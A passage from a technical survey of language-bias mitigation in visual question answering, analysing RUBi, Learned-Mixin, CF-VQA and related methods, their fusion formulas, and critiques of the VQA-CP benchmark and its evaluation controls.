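Clark and colleagues themselves report almost the same figures for Learned-Mixin on VQA-CP v2: 48.69% without the penalty and 52.05% with it. They tuned the penalty's strength on the test set because VQA-CP has no validation set, and they acknowledge this as an important caveat.

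The penalty adds about three points on VQA-CP v2 but lowers accuracy on VQA v2 from 63.26% to 56.35%. Most of that loss is on yes/no questions, where accuracy falls from 81.16% to 65.06%. Niu and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes the model overcorrect. However, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, reran Learned-Mixin +H and obtained 61.64% on VQA v2, with a similar 52.45% on VQA-CP v2. RUBi, which they also reran on UpDn, lost heavily on VQA v2, scoring only 50.56%. How much in-domain accuracy these methods lose seems to depend heavily on their implementation.

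In *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) withheld the question from the main model to test whether absorbing the prior explains the gains. Without the question, the main model cannot learn a shortcut from question to answer, so the branch has none to take over. RUBi performed poorly in this setting, but the image-only model still did much better when trained with Learned-Mixin +H than when trained normally. Han and colleagues attribute this improvement mainly to penalizing the most common training answers. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that many methods benefit because the common answers in VQA-CP's training data are rare in its test data.

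### Answering without the branch

After training, all three methods drop the question-only predictor and answer with the main model alone. For RUBi and Learned-Mixin, Niu and colleagues show that this ranks the answers by their natural indirect effect (NIE), which leaves the direct question path blocked. They use the causal graph without a direct path from the image to the answer, so

NIE = Z(q*, k) − Z(q*, k*)

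In RUBi, the fusion function, which combines the scores of the separate branches, is the masking formula. With Niu and colleagues' constant c standing in for each missing score, this gives

NIE = z_k σ(c) − c σ(c) = σ(c) (z_k − c)

Since σ(c) is positive and c and σ(c) are the same for every answer, the answer with the highest z_k also has the highest NIE. In the earlier example, the main model's logits for the green bananas were 2 for "yellow", 3 for "green" and 1 for "brown". If c is 0, σ(c) is 0.5 and the NIEs are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, so "green" has both the highest logit and the highest NIE.

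For Learned-Mixin, Niu and colleagues write the fusion function as log σ(z_k) + g(k) log σ(z_q), where g(k) is the weight calculated from K. The NIE is then

NIE = [log σ(z_k) + g(k) log σ(c)] − [log σ(c) + g(k*) log σ(c)]

Only log σ(z_k) differs between answers, and it rises whenever z_k rises, so the ranking is again the same. Niu and colleagues describe the NIE as proportional to z_k, which is not strictly true, but the method uses only the order of the answers. The result depends on using the same constant for every answer. If the stand-in for a missing question gave "yellow" a higher score than other answers, the NIE could rank the answers differently from the main model.

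This derivation does not cover adversarial regularization, because that method's question-only network never contributes to the answer scores. The method therefore has no fusion function and no direct question path to block.

Niu and colleagues object that dropping the branch also discards useful language context. The main model still receives the question and could learn through K which kind of answer the question needs, but the branch weakens the training signal for this. If the branch already lowers the scores of "yes" and "two" on color questions, learning to do the same reduces the main model's training loss only slightly, and the branch's help is lost when it is dropped. Clark and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback, that the main model learns less from examples the bias model already handles, which in effect reduces its training data.

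As evidence, Niu and colleagues show examples in which RUBi gives the wrong kind of answer. It often answers "none" to "what kind" questions, tends to answer "yes" or "no" when asked to choose between large and small, and names a color when asked for a type of flower. These examples were selected, and the accuracy results on "other" questions, which have the widest range of answers, are mixed. RUBi left accuracy at about 43.2% on S-MRL but lowered it from 46.05% to 39.61% on UpDn. Learned-Mixin lowered UpDn's accuracy by only half a point, to 45.58%, perhaps because its main model had learned from K which kind of answer each question needs.

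## Subtracting the question-only scores at test time

CF-VQA, a method by Niu and colleagues, keeps the question-only predictor after training and uses its scores to correct the answers, whereas RUBi and Learned-Mixin discard it. CF-VQA trains on the same biased data, then picks the answer with the highest total indirect effect (TIE) instead of the highest ordinary score.

### Three branches and two evaluations

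CF-VQA has one branch for each path in the causal graph, and each branch scores every candidate answer. The question-only branch produces z_q, the image-only branch produces z_v, and the main model, which receives both inputs, produces z_k. The main model can be any ordinary classifier, such as UpDn or S-MRL. The question-only branch is much smaller, with three fully connected layers on top of the question vector.

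A fusion function h combines the three scores into one. Niu and colleagues propose two versions:

SUM: h = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

Harmonic: h = log [Z / (1 + Z)], where Z = σ(z_q) σ(z_v) σ(z_k)

With SUM, a high score from one branch can make up for a low score from another. Harmonic multiplies the three sigmoids, so one very low score is enough to rule an answer out.

Training minimizes the sum of four terms:

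L = L_VQA + L_QA + L_VA + L_kl

L_QA is the cross-entropy loss of the question-only branch, which learns to predict the answer without the image. L_VA is the corresponding loss for the image-only branch. L_VQA is the cross-entropy loss of the fused score and trains all the branches together. Under SUM, L_VQA depends only on the total of the three scores, so its gradient is the same for each score. As in RUBi, the main model learns less from examples that the question-only branch already answers correctly.

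The subtraction also needs the score that an answer would get from the question alone. To calculate it, Niu and colleagues replace the scores of the two other branches with c, the learned constant that stands in for a missing input. At test time, the method evaluates the fusion function twice and takes the difference:

TIE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

Each branch runs only once per question. The second evaluation reuses z_q, so it adds almost no computation.

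The remaining loss term, L_kl, sets c. The value of c determines how sharply the second evaluation distinguishes between answers, and Niu and colleagues want it to be about as sharp as the first, because otherwise one of the two would dominate the difference. They therefore compare the probabilities that the softmax gives in each case:

L_kl = −(1/N) Σ p(a | q, v, k) log p(a | q, v*, k*)

where N is the number of answers. Strictly speaking, this is a cross-entropy, but apart from the factor 1/N it differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that does not depend on c. This term adjusts c and nothing else, so the branches cannot lower it by becoming more alike.

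### The green bananas

Suppose the network uses SUM, c and z_v are both zero, and the other scores for the photograph of green bananas are those below. "Banana" is also a possible answer because the classifier chooses from the same list of answers for every kind of question.

| Answer | z_q | z_k | Fused score | Score from the question alone | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3 | 0.5 | −0.030 | −0.049 | 0.019 |
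| green | 0.5 | 2 | −0.079 | −0.474 | 0.395 |
| banana | −4 | 2.2 | −1.953 | −4.018 | 2.065 |

The fused score narrowly favors "yellow". The subtraction gives "green" a higher TIE than "yellow", as intended, because the question alone accounts for nearly all of the score of "yellow", while the main model contributes much more to the score of "green". But "banana" has a higher TIE than both, although it is not a color and had by far the lowest fused score.

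The logarithm in the fusion function causes this. Subtracting two logarithms amounts to dividing the numbers inside them, so the TIE ranks answers by how many times larger σ becomes when the image is present. For "green", σ rises from 0.622 to 0.924, a factor of 1.5. For "banana", it rises from 0.018 to 0.142, which is still low but is an increase by a factor of almost eight.

Writing m for z_v + z_k, the contribution of the two branches that receive the image, the TIE under SUM simplifies to

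TIE = log [(exp(z_q) + exp(−2c)) / (exp(z_q) + exp(−m))]

As z_q grows, exp(z_q) dominates both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the TIE approaches zero. As z_q falls, the TIE approaches m − 2c. When m exceeds 2c, a higher question score therefore means a lower TIE. When m is below 2c, the TIE rises with z_q but stays negative, so the answer still ranks below every answer whose m exceeds 2c. The question score reduces how much the other evidence counts, leaving "yellow" with 4% of its m, "green" with 20% and "banana" with 94%.

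This discount does not distinguish useful context from harmful bias. It penalizes "yellow" for being the usual color of bananas and every color for being a plausible answer to a color question. Under SUM, any useful context must therefore come through K, so the main model itself has to give "banana" a low score when the question asks for a color.

The subtraction also penalizes "green" more than discarding the question-only branch would. If the main model answered alone, "banana" would need a z_k above 2 to beat "green", but with the subtraction, 0.41 is enough. Niu and colleagues chose the TIE to keep the question as context, but under SUM the TIE works against that aim.

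### How other fusion functions treat the question

The Harmonic function is milder. Its TIE can be written as

TIE = log (r / s) + log [(1 + s σ(z_q)) / (1 + r σ(z_q))]

where r = σ(z_v) σ(z_k) and s = σ(c)². Only the last term depends on the question, and it always lies between −0.69 and 0.69. The ranking therefore stays fairly close to the one that the other two branches would give by themselves.

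RUBi's function has the opposite tendency. Niu and colleagues add the subtraction to RUBi by changing a few lines of its code, so that the score at test time is

TIE = (z_k − c) σ(z_q)

Here a higher question score raises the TIE whenever z_k exceeds c. With the same branch scores as before, the three functions give these results:

| Answer | SUM, c = 0 | Harmonic, c = 0 | RUBi, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
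| yellow | 0.019 | 0.173 | 0.10 |
| green | 0.395 | 0.469 | 1.00 |
| banana | 2.065 | 0.584 | 0.03 |

Only RUBi's function picks "green". The factor σ(z_q) is 0.62 for "green" but 0.02 for "banana", so the question restricts the answers to colors even if the main model has not learned to. However, the factor is 0.95 for "yellow", so part of the bias remains. If the main model gave "yellow" a score of 1.5 instead of 0.5, "yellow" would win with a TIE of 1.05, although the main model still preferred "green". Raising c above 0.56 would restore "green", because subtracting c lowers the TIE more for answers with higher question scores.

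Niu and colleagues show examples in which the subtraction gives RUBi a more suitable kind of answer. For the question "Where on the cow's body is there a tag?", RUBi alone gave "yes" a probability of 76.8%, while the corrected version answered "ear". The factor σ(z_q) should suppress answers that, like "yes" here, don't fit the question. In one failure, the corrected model answered "vegetables" for a picture of peas, which RUBi alone had identified with a probability of 97.3%. The researchers observe that the method tends towards broad answers.

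### Choosing the stand-in for a missing input

A poor choice of c can keep the correction from working. The table below repeats the SUM calculation for the green bananas with four values of c. The last column shows how sharp the question-only evaluation is. For comparison, the full fused score gives "yellow" a probability of 0.48.

| c | TIE of yellow | TIE of green | TIE of banana | Probability of "yellow" from the question alone |
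|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.019 | 5.425 | 8.047 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.395 | 2.065 | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | −0.024 | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.48 |
| 3 | −0.030 | −0.077 | −1.826 | 0.35 |

When c is very large, z_q + 2c is large for every answer, so log σ(z_q + 2c) is always close to zero. The method then subtracts almost nothing, so the TIE nearly equals the ordinary fused score and "yellow" again scores highest, as in the last row.

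When c is very negative, the method subtracts the question score in full and risks overcorrecting. The subtracted term, log σ(z_q + 2c), is then almost exactly z_q + 2c, which still differs between answers because z_q does. With c at −3, "banana" leads "green" by 2.6, compared with 1.7 when c is zero. Niu and colleagues conclude instead that a very small c also undoes the correction. They reason that the question-only score goes to minus infinity for every answer, and they replace it with a single, extremely negative constant. Subtracting the same constant from every answer would leave the ranking unchanged, but the scores do not become equal as they fall.

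Minimizing L_kl on just this photograph and these three answers would give a c of about 1.1, where the two evaluations are about equally sharp. "Green" would then be ahead of "yellow" by only 0.01, and "banana" would still be first. In practice, the network learns one c from the whole training set.

Niu and colleagues also tried two alternatives to a single constant, using S-MRL on VQA-CP v2. One gave each answer a value that followed its frequency in the training data. The other learned a separate value for each answer without any constraint. With ordinary training, S-MRL scores 38.46%.

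| Stand-in for a missing input | SUM | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for all answers | 55.05 | 51.27 |
| Values that follow the training frequencies | 38.06 | 46.29 |
| A separately learned value for each answer | 27.52 | 31.27 |

The researchers suggest that the constant gives a "safe" estimate of the question's effect, but this does little to explain why the others fail. The result in the last row may arise because values that are free to vary by answer can capture more than the prior. If L_kl sets them, they will tend to be high for any answer that the full model often gives, and the subtraction will then penalize that answer even where the image supports it. The scores by question type fit this explanation. Accuracy on yes/no questions was only 28.00% with SUM, far below the 50% expected from choosing between "yes" and "no" at random, so the model must often have picked the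 wrong one or given some other answer. On number questions, it scored 37.88%, well above the 21.50% for the single constant.

For Learned-Mixin, Niu and colleagues could not find a suitable stand-in automatically. With its fusion function, the TIE ranks answers by

log σ(z_k) + (g(k) − c_g) log σ(z_q)

where g(k) is again the learned weight of the question-only scores, and c_g stands in for it when K is absent. If c_g is smaller than g(k), a high question score still helps an answer, and if it is larger, a high question score counts against it. Niu and colleagues report that the best c_g raises accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by more than 8 points, but training with L_kl does not find it. They suggest that this is because c_g is a weight, while L_kl was designed for an answer score. There is also no general reason why the value that makes two distributions equally sharp should be the one that gives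 the most correct answers. And since they identified the best value from accuracy on the test set, the 8 points show what a well-chosen constant could achieve, not what a user without the test answers should expect.

### Results on VQA-CP v2

In the table below, "main model only" means that Niu and colleagues trained all the branches but answered with z_k alone, as RUBi and Learned-Mixin do. The difference between that row and the one beneath it is the effect of adding the subtraction after training.

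| UpDn | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.69 | 43.17 | 12.53 | 41.72 |
| SUM, main model only | 47.29 | 72.26 | 12.54 | 43.74 |
| SUM with subtraction | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 |
| Harmonic, main model only | 47.97 | 69.19 | 18.80 | 44.86 |
| Harmonic with subtraction | 49.74 | 74.81 | 18.46 | 45.19 |

With SUM, training alone adds 9.6 points and the subtraction another 6.3. Niu and colleagues' code records both kinds of answer from the same training run, so they can be compared directly. Chance variation is unlikely to explain the difference, since the standard deviation over five runs with SUM was only 0.1 points. With Harmonic, the subtraction adds just 1.8 points, which is consistent with the formulas, because the question score can change the TIE by only a limited amount.

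With SUM, the subtraction raised accuracy from 48.27% to 55.05% for S-MRL and from 43.98% to 50.15% for SAN. Niu and colleagues made 24 such comparisons, across both versions of VQA-CP, three base models, two fusion functions, and graphs with and without the direct image path, and accuracy rose in 23. The exception was UpDn with Harmonic on VQA-CP v1, where overall accuracy fell from 55.75% to 55.16% because accuracy on number questions dropped from 24.72% to 16.14%.

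The scores in the table imply that, with SUM, yes/no questions account for 88% of the improvement from subtraction, though they make up only about 29% of the test. Accuracy on "other" questions rose by only 1.2 points. Since it did not fall, wrong kinds of answers like "banana" cannot have become much more common overall. The main models had presumably learned enough context through K to avoid most of them.

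A simple example suggests why the subtraction affects yes/no questions so strongly. Suppose "yes" is the usual training answer to a question, and the question-only scores are 3 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The image is hard to interpret, and the main model scores "yes" only slightly higher than "no", at 0.5 to 0.4. Under SUM, with c and z_v at zero, the TIE is 0.019 for "yes" and 0.276 for "no", so the method answers "no" even though "yes" had the higher score from both the question and the main model. When the image gives the main model little evidence, the subtraction tends to reverse the prior. These reversals are often correct on VQA-CP, where the common training answers are rare in the test set, so a score of 91% does not by itself establish that the model makes better use of the image.

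Adding the subtraction to RUBi on S-MRL raised accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69%:

| RUBi on S-MRL | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model only | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 |
| With subtraction | 54.69 | 89.90 | 32.39 | 42.01 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the explanation that the subtraction helps by keeping useful context. RUBi's fusion function is the one that keeps it, and the benefit should be greatest on "other" questions, which have the widest range of possible answers, but accuracy on those questions fell by 1.2 points. The selected examples do show better-suited answers, but the corrected model must have lost at least as many correct answers elsewhere in that category. RUBi's results also varied more between runs than those with SUM or Harmonic, with a standard deviation of about one point.

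### Why number questions barely improve

With UpDn and SUM, CF-VQA answers only 13.03% of number questions correctly, and Niu and colleagues call these questions an open problem. *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias in Robust Visual Question Answering* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026) argues that a question-only branch cannot capture the bias in counting because much of that bias comes from the image.

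They took the VQA-CP v2 test questions on which UpDn and a question-only model gave the same answer, and compared the two models' logits. UpDn's logit was on average 5.65 higher on counting questions and 0.93 higher on the rest. The image evidently made UpDn more confident in the usual number. They also found that one dimension of UpDn's joint features changes steadily with the number of objects, except for "2", which is so common in the training data that it falls out of order and overlaps with "1".

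Zhao and Jiang therefore train a separate bias model for counting questions that receives the image as well as the question. Accuracy on number questions rose from 21.55% with a question-only bias model for every question to 47.65% with the separate model for counting. Their full method, VDB, reaches 52.63% on number questions and 61.94% overall. VDB uses the bias models only to adjust the training targets and discards them afterwards, so a high score on VQA-CP does not require subtraction at test time.

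However, the gain on number questions may not require the image. Song, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Dual-debiasing VQA Model based on Counterfactual Causal Effect*, obtained a similar improvement with a branch that ranks answers by question type alone. Their method, DCCE, adds this branch to CF-VQA's question-only branch. The new branch takes the frequency with which each answer follows the question's opening words in the training data and multiplies its logarithm by a learned weight, much as Learned-Mixin does. The image affects this weight without changing the ranking.

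DCCE combines the scores in the same way as SUM, with z_t for the question type and without an image-only branch:

TIE = log σ(z_q + z_t + z_k) − log σ(z_q + z_t + c)

The discount analyzed above therefore applies to z_q and z_t together. Song and colleagues tested each branch separately and both at once, using UpDn:

| Branches | VQA-CP v2, main model only | VQA-CP v2, with subtraction | Number questions, with subtraction | VQA v2, with subtraction |
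|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 46.47 | 53.55 | 13.03 | 63.54 |
| Question type only | 55.98 | 58.93 | 51.05 | 49.96 |
| Both | 55.15 | 59.12 | 45.74 | 61.01 |

The question-type branch alone does almost as well as both branches together on VQA-CP v2, but its accuracy is 11 points lower on VQA v2. Subtraction still helps, but again mainly on yes/no questions. With both branches, it raises accuracy from 78.89% to 91.12% on yes/no questions, but only from 43.92% to 45.74% on number questions. Training had already produced nearly all the improvement in counting.

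The question-type branch doesn't use the image to rank answers, so it probably helps by discouraging the usual numbers. Song and colleagues note that a model could score about 60% on the "How many" questions in the VQA-CP test data just by answering "1". If training favors "2", as Zhao and Jiang report, a method that suppresses "2" will often produce "1", whether or not it has learned to count.

### Other variants

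*Eliminating the Language Bias for Visual Question Answering with fine-grained Causal Intervention* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) divides the language prior into smaller parts. For "What color is the banana?", its CIBi method distinguishes the link between "banana" and "yellow", the answers that usually follow "What color", and the answers that follow the two in combination. CIBi masks words in its question-only branch's input and trains the main model to produce similar joint features when synonyms replace parts of the question. Built on CF-VQA with S-MRL, it raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 55.05% to 57.62%. Accuracy rose from 21.50% to 41.63% on number questions but fell from 45.61% to 44.31% on "other" questions.

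It is less clear why CIBi works. Liu and colleagues' training formula subtracts the question-only score from the main model's score, whereas CF-VQA adds the two during training and subtracts only at test time. A main model trained on the difference would have to learn the prior more strongly to offset the subtraction, and CIBi then removes the question-only branch before testing. The gain may therefore come more from the synonym training than from the subtraction.

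More recent work tends to combine subtraction with other techniques or to also target bias from the image. *Counterfactual causal inference for robust visual question answering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds synthetic training examples and a loss that contrasts matching and mismatched ones. MCD, a counterfactual method from 2025, addresses both language and image bias. Zhao and Jiang's comparison lists its accuracy on VQA-CP v2 as 61.87%, about 8 points above CF-VQA on the same base model. On number questions, MCD scores 53.62%.

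The same subtraction can serve other tasks if researchers redraw the causal graph. *Boosting Temporal Sentence Grounding via Causal Inference* (2025) applies it to finding the part of a video that a sentence describes. A model can guess that part from the video without using the sentence, so the method subtracts the scores of a video-only branch. Which effect counts as the bias depends on what the designers assign to each path. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025), which deals with multimodal language models, defines the mediator as the misleading context in the text and image, so it keeps the natural direct effect, which CF-VQA removes.

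## Checking whether a debiased model has learned to look

The methods that absorb or subtract the language prior are known mainly for their results on VQA-CP, where a model can also raise its score merely by avoiding the common training answers. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, by Teney and colleagues, showed how much avoidance alone can raise the score. Researchers still rely on the benchmark. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes its two versions as the main datasets for studying bias in VQA models, and Zhao and Jiang used both in 2026.

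### Three objections to the use of VQA-CP

Teney and colleagues object that the test answers are predictable from the training answers. The two distributions are roughly inverse, since an answer that often follows a certain question opening in training seldom follows it in the test. On yes/no questions, a model that avoids the usual answer can only give the other one. Some methods exploit this inversion deliberately, and others do so by penalizing answers that are predictable from the question. Many of these methods would fail or need substantial changes if the bias had another source, such as the images.

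They also object to how researchers choose settings, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers choose the settings that give the highest test accuracy. But an out-of-distribution test is supposed to imitate a situation where nobody knows the test distribution. If one setting happens to reverse the training answers, researchers will choose it, even if nobody designed the method to do that.

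The last objection is that researchers measure in-domain accuracy on a different copy of the model, which they retrain on VQA v2. That dataset pairs photographs so that "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so a method that reverses the usual answer has little effect there. The copy trained on VQA-CP may therefore do badly on in-domain questions without anyone noticing. To check for this, Teney and colleagues set aside 8,000 random questions from the VQA-CP training data and tested the same trained model on these and on the test set.

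### High scores without better vision

The simplest control ignores the image and draws answers at random. It counts how often each answer occurs with each question opening in the training data, inverts these frequencies, and samples from the result. For example, if 80% of the training answers to one type of question are "yes" and 20% are "no", the inverses are 1.25 and 5, which rescale to 20% and 80%. If the test frequencies are the reverse of the training frequencies, these random draws will be right 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time, compared with 32% for draws from the original frequencies. Always answering "no" would score 80%.

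On VQA-CP v2, this control scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, higher than any published method in the comparison. Another control excludes the highest-scoring answer of an ordinary UpDn classifier. This raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 42.98% to 82.44%, although the network had learned nothing new.

The random-image regularizer is closer to a real debiasing method. During training, it also pairs each question with an image from another question and penalizes, with weight λ, the probability the model gives the original answer.

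| Method | Test: all | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other | Held-out in-domain: all | VQA v2 after retraining: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted random answers | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 | 27.52 |
| UpDn | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 | 31.84 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
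| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

With λ at 12, the regularizer reached 55.37% on the test, but in-domain accuracy fell by 10.5 points. When retrained on VQA v2, the model lost only 2.7 points, so results on that dataset don't show most of the loss. The difference is larger on yes/no questions, where accuracy fell from 79.45% to 64.22% on the held-out questions but only from 77.66% to 76.53% on VQA v2.

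Random answers fail on "other" questions because there are too many possible answers. But a simple classifier can recognize the three kinds of question more than 99% of the time, so a system could give random answers to yes/no and number questions and use ordinary UpDn for the rest. Based on the question shares implied by the table, this system would score about 56%, higher than CF-VQA's best result of 55.05%, even though it would have no practical use.

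Teney and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods on "other" questions alone. When they trained and tested on only these questions, the random-image regularizer with λ = 4 gained 2.0 points on the test set and lost 2.3 in-domain. Gradient supervision, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, trains models on pairs of similar examples with different answers. It gained about 1.4 points on both sets. These gains are much smaller than those usually reported, but guessing is unlikely to explain an improvement on both sets.

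### What the controls imply for CF-VQA

With UpDn and the SUM fusion function, most of CF-VQA's gain in test accuracy from subtraction comes from yes/no questions. CF-VQA scores 91.15% on these questions, while the inverted random answers score 83.25%. However, random draws are a weak version of this control, because always choosing the answer that was rarer in training would score higher. On number questions, CF-VQA scores 13.03%, far below the random answers.

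The *Supplementary Materials for "Counterfactual VQA"* (2021) gives the in-domain results that Teney and colleagues asked for, measured on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training data. All figures in this table are for answers chosen after subtraction.

| Variant | Test: all | Test: yes/no | Held-out in-domain: all | Held-out in-domain: yes/no | VQA v2 after retraining: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
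| UpDn, Harmonic | 49.74 | 74.81 | 65.47 | 79.09 | 63.73 |
| UpDn, SUM | 53.55 | 91.15 | 60.29 | 66.32 | 63.54 |
| S-MRL, Harmonic | 51.27 | 77.80 | 63.08 | 75.76 | 62.49 |
| S-MRL, SUM | 55.05 | 90.61 | 57.86 | 66.24 | 60.94 |

The test and VQA v2 figures here come from the main paper by Niu and colleagues, because the supplement swaps the figures for the two middle rows. The supplement's in-domain figures seem to be labelled correctly, because the 66.32% on yes/no questions is close to the other SUM result and the 75.76% is closer to the other Harmonic result. Niu and Zhang also later reported the same in-domain figures for S-MRL with SUM.

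With UpDn, changing from Harmonic to SUM raises yes/no accuracy by 16.3 points on the test set and lowers it by 12.8 points in-domain. Accuracy on "other" questions hardly changes on either set. Most of SUM's advantage on VQA-CP therefore comes from trading accuracy on one set of yes/no questions for accuracy on another where the usual answers are reversed. This trade isn't visible in the copies retrained on VQA v2, where the two variants differ by only 0.2 points.

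Harmonic does much better on this check. Its in-domain accuracy of 65.47% is slightly above the 64.73% that Teney and colleagues measured for ordinary UpDn, and its test accuracy of 49.74% is well above their 38.82%. A model that only reversed the usual answers could not do both. But most of the test improvement came from training, and only 1.8 points came from the subtraction. The Harmonic and UpDn figures also come from different implementations. The supplement gives no in-domain result for the same network without subtraction, so the exact effect of subtraction on in-domain accuracy is unknown.

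Even the small gain on "other" questions depends on which UpDn result is used as the baseline. CF-VQA with SUM scores higher on these questions than Niu and colleagues' rerun of UpDn, but about a point lower than the published UpDn result in their table.

Niu and colleagues defend CF-VQA by citing its stable accuracy on VQA v2. With UpDn and SUM it scores 63.54%, against 63.48% for UpDn alone, whereas Learned-Mixin +H loses about seven points. Accuracy is less stable with S-MRL and SUM, at 60.94% against 63.10% for S-MRL alone. In their 2020 preprint, they concluded from the VQA v2 results that CF-VQA does not overcorrect. In the published version, they claim only that it is more robust than Learned-Mixin +H. Both claims rely on retrained copies, so neither answers the objection to retraining.

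Niu and colleagues also defend CF-VQA on the grounds that it generates no training examples. They argue that methods that do, such as the random-image regularizer, change the training prior and defeat the purpose of VQA-CP. This is a fair reason to compare the two groups separately, and all four CF-VQA variants have higher in-domain accuracy than the regularizer with λ at 12. But a method can still reverse the answers at test time without changing the training data. In the supplement, they also acknowledge that CF-VQA may sometimes ignore the content of the image.

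### Gains from pointing at the wrong regions

Methods that try to improve vision directly are open to the same doubt. HINT and SCR fine-tune UpDn so that its answers depend more on the parts of the image that matter for the question. HINT learns these parts from maps of human attention, and SCR learns them from people's written explanations. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong parts of the image in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. All three also worked on the paper by Teney and colleagues, so the two critiques are not independent.

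| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP v2 test | SCR, VQA-CP v2 test |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

UpDn alone scored 40.1%, so training on random regions produced the whole gain. The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant. The versions trained on relevant regions and the other versions were both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions.

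Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning the extra training objective keeps the model from fitting the training answers so closely. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR. On VQA v2, where the prior still helps, both methods lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

To test this explanation, the researchers added a loss term that uses no information about the image and pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one. Suppose that 90% of the answers to a type of question are "yes" and that a model relies on the question alone. UpDn scores each answer separately, so ordinary training moves the probabilities of "yes" and "no" towards 0.9 and 0.1, which are 4.4 logits apart. With the extra term at equal weight, the probabilities that minimize the loss are half as large, 0.45 and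 0.05, and only 2.7 logits apart. The term therefore reduces the lead of the most common answer, but it also weakens what the model has learned from the image.

Applying this term to just 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about the same as with HINT and SCR. Validation accuracy on VQA v2 fell to 62.6%, a smaller drop than with either method.

Training on relevant regions improved the models' grounding slightly but not their accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often a correct answer depended most on a region outside the three most relevant ones. This happened for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, both lower than for the versions trained on the wrong regions.

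Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments underestimate these methods. The image features given to a classifier often lack the relevant object or describe it wrongly, so pointing the model to the right region cannot help. They found that grounding methods can be much more effective when this problem is corrected. Their result supports the idea of grounding but does not change the explanation for the earlier gains on VQA-CP.

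### Tests on rare answers and counterexamples

A model can be tested on unusual answers without an artificial training set. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) builds GQA-OOD from GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about real photographs. Models train on the usual GQA training set and are then scored separately on rare and common answers.

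The researchers group questions by context, such as questions about the color of a rose. They keep only groups with uneven answers, meaning that the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum possible value is below 0.9. An answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the average answer count in its group, and otherwise to the head.

Suppose a group has 100 questions about the color of bananas. The answer is "yellow" for 70 of them, "green" for 15, "brown" for 10 and "black" for 5. The normalized entropy is 0.66, so the group stays. The average count is 25 and the limit is 30, which puts "yellow" in the head and the other colors in the tail. Questions about green bananas count towards tail accuracy, but "green" isn't always the right answer, so a model gains nothing by reversing its prior everywhere. GQA-OOD also has a validation set of the same kind, so researchers can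 choose settings without using the test set.

Tail accuracy can reveal reliance on the prior that overall accuracy misses. Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on the balanced and unbalanced versions of GQA. Overall accuracy differed by 0.9 points (60.7% and 59.8%), while tail accuracy differed by 3.5 points (45.4% and 41.9%). With the strictest definition of a rare answer, the tail gap was 6.3 points.

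They then tested methods that had been successful on VQA-CP:

| Method on UpDn | Tail accuracy | Head accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.1 | 49.1 |
| RUBi | 35.7 | 40.8 |
| RUBi, keeping the question-only branch | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| Learned-Mixin | 32.2 | 35.9 |
| Fixed product with the bias model | 30.8 | 34.5 |

RUBi and Learned-Mixin had raised accuracy on VQA-CP, but here they lowered it for both rare and common answers. The gap between the two narrowed only because accuracy on common answers fell further. RUBi recovered fully when it kept its question-only branch for answering, which suggests that the branch held information the main model needed even for rare answers. This agrees with Niu and colleagues' argument that dropping the branch discards useful context, though Kervadec and colleagues did not test subtraction.

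They also trained a model that received a correct list of the objects in each image instead of features from a detector. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Much of the ordinary models' dependence on common answers may therefore come from poor visual recognition, which correcting the answer scores cannot fix.

Dancette and colleagues used their mined rules to build a test called VQA-CE. One such rule is to answer "tennis" to a question about sport when a racket is visible. The test contains the 63,298 counterexamples in the VQA v2 validation set, which are questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. Another 147,681 questions, the easy set, have at least one matching rule that gives the right answer. The test works on any model trained on VQA v2, without retraining. UpDn scored 63.52% on the whole validation set but only 33.91% on the counterexamples.

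The table compares several debiasing methods with UpDn. The first column of figures shows the change on VQA-CP v2, and the other two show the changes for models trained on VQA v2.

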